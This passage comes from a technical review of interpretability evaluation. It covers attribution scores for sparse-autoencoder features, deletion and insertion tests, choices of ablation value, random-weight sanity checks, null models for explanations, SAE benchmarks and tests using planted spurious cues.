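All eight participants also corrected both errors, including some who had not identified the problem or the responsible feature. A successful correction is therefore weak evidence that someone has understood the error. Participants warned that switching off a feature could have side effects and that a fix for one picture might not work on others. Labarta and colleagues add that participants always saw the scores before they could change activations, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

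It is still unclear how much CLIP's text prompts protect against spurious features. Dreyer and colleagues found them more robust than linear classifiers, but *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) reports that CLIP still relies too heavily on backgrounds. Its method groups similar patches of an image, masks one group at a time and measures the change in the prediction. The two findings are compatible, since text prompts can be more robust than linear classifiers and still leave CLIP too reliant on backgrounds.

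*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends feature scores to models that generate text about pictures. The researchers trained SAEs on versions of Qwen and Gemma and used them to trace how training examples influence an answer. They multiply each feature's activation by a gradient to explain a training example's estimated influence rather than the output score. On questions about pictures, removing the 256 features ranked highest by influence changed 38.3% of Gemma's answers, compared with 8.3% for the top 256 by activation.

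## Testing whether component scores reflect the model

Researchers who call component scores faithful usually rely on a deletion or insertion test. A ranking does well on either test if it puts the components with the largest effects first. Both tests depend only on the order, so scores of 10, 9 and 1 get the same result as scores of 3, 2 and 1. A good result therefore doesn't show that the first component matters ten times as much as the last.

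### Redundant components

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example of redundancy. A network copies its input (0 or 1) into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is active. To apply the tests to this example, suppose a third component, C, adds 0.1 to the output, and all three are active.

| Order | Output after each deletion | Output after each insertion |
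|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.1, 0.1, 0 | 1, 1, 1.1 |
| A, C, B | 1.1, 1, 0 | 1, 1.1, 1.1 |
| C, A, B | 1, 1, 0 | 0.1, 1.1, 1.1 |

The first order is best for deletion, because the output collapses only when both copies are gone. The second is best for insertion, because once one copy is restored, the other adds nothing. No order is best on both tests, so reporting only one can make a method look better because of how it treats duplicates. Ablating components one at a time produces the third order, since A and B each get a score of 0, as in the saturation example.

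Deletion also can't show which explanation is right. Keeping only A, only B or both reproduces the original network's output perfectly, and preferring smaller explanations doesn't decide between A and B. Méloux and colleagues test the explanations by forcing A to 1 when the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0, so it is ruled out. Doing the same to B rules out the explanation that includes only A.

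Activation patching can therefore reveal redundancy that deletion misses. It works here because we know which components to patch. In a large network, the redundant components may differ between images, and Méloux and colleagues regard finding the right interventions as an open problem.

### Zero, mean and resampled activations

Every deletion test needs a replacement value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model. Two common alternatives are the component's mean activation and its activation on another input (resampling).

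The best replacement value depends on the component. If its activations on four images are 0, 0, 0 and 8, the mean is 2, which never occurs. Resampling always gives a real value, but a quarter of the time that value is 8, which may make later layers respond as if the image contained the object the component detects. Zero is the natural choice here. The mean is better for a component whose activation is always near 10.

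In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a prediction. The replacement removes information about the input, which is the effect an importance score should measure. It can also add false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing.

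To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant that did the least damage to each component's task. This constant carries no information about the input either, so any extra damage from another replacement must come from spoofing. They tested attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2-small, a language model, on sentences where it has to choose the correct name from two. They also compared each method's importance ranking with the ranking they got by using replacement activations from the same sentence with different names.

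| Replacement value | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with the name-swapping method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing therefore accounted for nearly 90% of the damage from zero ablation and about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation. The best constant is still an imperfect reference. Finding it takes a separate optimisation for each component, the component may never take that value, and Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain.

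*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found that setting components to zero disrupted a language model more than setting them to their mean, since the reduced model needed more components to keep performing well when zero was used. But image models can behave differently. Morcos and colleagues found that using the mean did more damage than using zero on CIFAR-10, perhaps because a ReLU channel is often inactive anyway. An SAE feature is also zero on most images, so setting one to zero is normal for the network.

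Switching off hundreds of features at once is more likely to put the network in an unusual state than switching off a few. Fel and colleagues measured how far their reconstructed activations were from the nearest real ones. Applying the same measure to partly deleted activations would show where along a deletion curve they stop resembling real ones.

### When the test repeats the method

Fel and colleagues prove that gradient×input is optimal in the next-to-last layer, but their proof also reveals a weakness of the tests. No other method can score higher there, because deleting a concept repeats the gradient×input calculation.

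The choice of reference value can change which attribution method performs best. Suppose the class score is the sum of two components, with activations of 10 and 4 on this image and averages of 10 and 1 over the dataset. Setting each component to zero lowers the score by 10 and 4 points, respectively, while setting each to its mean lowers it by 0 and 3. Gradient×input ranks the first component higher, which matches the zero test but not the mean test. Both tests are legitimate, because the first component supplies most of the score, both on this image and on average, while the second explains why the score is higher than usual on this image.

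An ablation test is still the right way to check whether scores predict the effects of ablation, but it can't show whether ablation to zero is a good definition of importance. Comparisons would be more informative if researchers also tested each score with a reference value that its method did not use.

### Networks with random weights

In the next-to-last layer, gradient×input predicts the effects of ablations perfectly even in an untrained network, because the class score is still a weighted sum of that layer's activations. A perfect faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a component represents anything the network has learned.

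In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a way to test whether pixel attributions reflect the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either in one layer at a time or cumulatively until every layer was random, and compared the heatmaps before and after. If a heatmap stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. They also compared heatmaps from networks trained on correct labels and on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, hardly depended on the weights or the training data. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass.

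Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that a method can fail this control for other reasons. (Several of them had helped develop LRP, which also scores poorly on it.) The usual similarity measure is close to its minimum for two unrelated heatmaps, so a method that returns pure noise scores almost perfectly.

Randomising only the upper layers also leaves much of the computation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16 when they randomised everything above layer 12. In a ResNet-34, which has connections that bypass individual layers, the class scores after randomising one layer were still correlated with the original scores.

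They also found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, Input×Gradient and integrated gradients in a test that replaced parts of the image with blurred copies. This pixel deletion test has the weaknesses described above, so it doesn't settle which methods are best. But it shows that the two kinds of test can rank the same methods in nearly opposite orders.

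The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object in the trained network, and their heatmaps for an untrained network were visibly different. Part of the earlier failure may therefore have come from using pictures in which one object stands out whatever the network has learned.

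For hidden components, the control works differently depending on which weights are randomized. If we randomize only the layers above a channel, the channel still responds to the same pattern. Binder and colleagues showed that a strongly active channel is also likely to keep contributing strongly, so we should expect some similarity in the scores. If we randomize the whole network, channel 361 responds to a different pattern, and comparing its old and new relevance is pointless. We can then compare only summaries, such as how well the scores predict the effects of ablations or how similar a channel's reference images look to each other.

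### Component scores as statistical estimates

The dead salmon in the title of Méloux and colleagues' paper comes from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The researchers had not corrected for the many comparisons they made.

Méloux and colleagues collect similar cases from AI research. In networks with random weights, heatmaps can still look plausible, and simple classifiers can read information from the activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows that SAEs can also find features that look interpretable in such networks. In one of Méloux and colleagues' own experiments, linear classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer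 of the language model BERT much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies.

Their proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate, as one would treat a measurement in a clinical trial. Such an estimate needs a null model, which shows what the same analysis finds when there is nothing to find. If $T$ measures how good the explanation is and $T_b$ is the same measure on the $b$-th of $B$ null models, the p-value is

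$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If a researcher searches 512 channels and picks the one whose reference images look most alike, each $T_b$ should also be the best result from 512 channels. Otherwise the analysis fails to correct for multiple comparisons, which was the mistake in the salmon study.

The null model must suit the claim being tested. Comparison with a randomly weighted network tests whether training made a difference, but Méloux and colleagues call beating such a network a low bar. Randomly rotating a layer's activations tests whether its channels are better units than arbitrary directions. Zhou and colleagues ablated random directions for a similar purpose.

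Not every component score needs a null model, however. For gradient×input in the next-to-last layer, $T$ is perfect in both trained and random networks, so the p-value is 1. The component score can still be correct, because a claim like "ablating this channel would lower the score by 2 points" can be true of any network. A null model is necessary when someone claims that the network has learned to detect watermarks and relies on them.

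An estimate also needs an uncertainty. If a component's mean relevance over 200 images is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 1.4, the standard error is about 0.1, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. A gradient score for a single image has no such sampling error, because repeating the calculation gives the same number. Its uncertainty comes from the choices of the researcher, who could report how much the score varies with the reference value, the propagation rule or the SAE's random seed, for example.

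Finally, researchers should compare an explanation with at least one alternative. If the claim is that a classifier recognises safes by a watermark in the pictures, one alternative is that either the watermark or the safe is enough. Researchers can test this with pictures that contain only one of the two. When the evidence fits several explanations equally well, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them.

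Some researchers would rather judge explanations by their usefulness. Méloux and colleagues are sympathetic, but reply that a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if it lacks a null model. They exempt from this requirement exploratory work, which aims to suggest hypotheses, and studies of what people understand. The exemption covers much of the work on image models, where researchers often start by browsing reference images. Adding null models to existing methods takes little compute, since several need no retraining and at most one forward pass.

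### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of control to the dictionary instead of the network. They trained SAEs on language models while restricting some parts to random values. In the most successful version, every feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. In 2,304 dimensions, this makes it practically impossible for any of the 73,728 features to line up with a given true feature. The table shows results for ordinary SAEs and the best restricted ones.

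| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting when a feature is active from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that the restricted SAEs match the ordinary ones. Across their models and variants, ordinary SAEs were significantly better at reconstructing activations in all 30 comparisons, at recognising concepts in 21 of 30, and at changing facts in 20 of 30. But the gaps are small enough that a good result on these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs.

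They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four kinds of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs found mainly the most frequent features. A spurious feature that appears in only a few images could therefore easily be missed, and attribution can't score a component that isn't in the dictionary.

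Their evidence on image models is more limited. They compared trained and untrained SAEs on CLIP by looking at example images, without scoring them. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

### A benchmark with edited images

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) provide a more systematic test for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2. For each attribute that people had labelled in the images, such as a striped belly, they looked for up to three features that together were active on the images with that attribute. They then used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene, and checked the edits automatically and by hand.

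Their score measures whether the matched features respond to the edit:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the change in the share of images on which the added attribute's features are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same change for the removed attribute. Suppose an edit turns plain breasts into spotted ones. If the share of images with active "spotted" features rises by 50 percentage points and the share with active "plain" features falls by 30, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

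The score fell to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and match quality also dropped clearly. Other measures failed this control. A measure based on the similarity of the images that activate a feature barely changed, which is a reason for caution about the closely related clarity score in SemanticLens. On a measure of whether similar images stay close together, the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones.

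Adding features did not always help. For one kind of SAE on the bird images, the matches kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. It is unclear whether this advice applies to the 30,000-feature SAEs that Dreyer and colleagues used on CLIP, which are far larger than any in the benchmark.

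The benchmark covers only attributes that people have labelled, and it tests what makes a feature respond but not how the feature affects the output. As a next step, Klotz and colleagues suggest changing the features directly and observing how a classifier's predictions change.

### Planted cues

Researchers can test relevance itself by adding a cue, such as a border, caption or patch of noise, to the training images of one class, training a classifier and checking whether the scores point to the cue. They also have to confirm that the network relies on the cue, because it may not, as with the captions on the cab pictures in the TCAV experiment. They can detect false alarms with a second network, for which the cue is present but uninformative. Achtibat and colleagues included both checks in their border study.

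This kind of test avoids the circularity of ablation tests, since the answer comes from how the researchers built the data. But that answer is about the input, so even if we know that a classifier uses a border, we don't know which channels carry the information or how much relevance each should get. Two methods could both reveal the border but rank the channels differently, and the test would not show which ranking was better.

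Success with planted cues is also weak evidence about unknown ones. A method that finds 19 of 20 planted cues would not necessarily find 95% of the spurious features in an ordinary dataset. Planted cues tend to be simple, frequent and easy to recognise, and the person checking usually knows what to look for. Delzer and Bender's results with SpRAy show how much a cue's complexity can matter. Failures are easier to interpret. If a method misses a thick border that the classifier demonstrably relies on, there is little reason to trust it to find a faint red tint.
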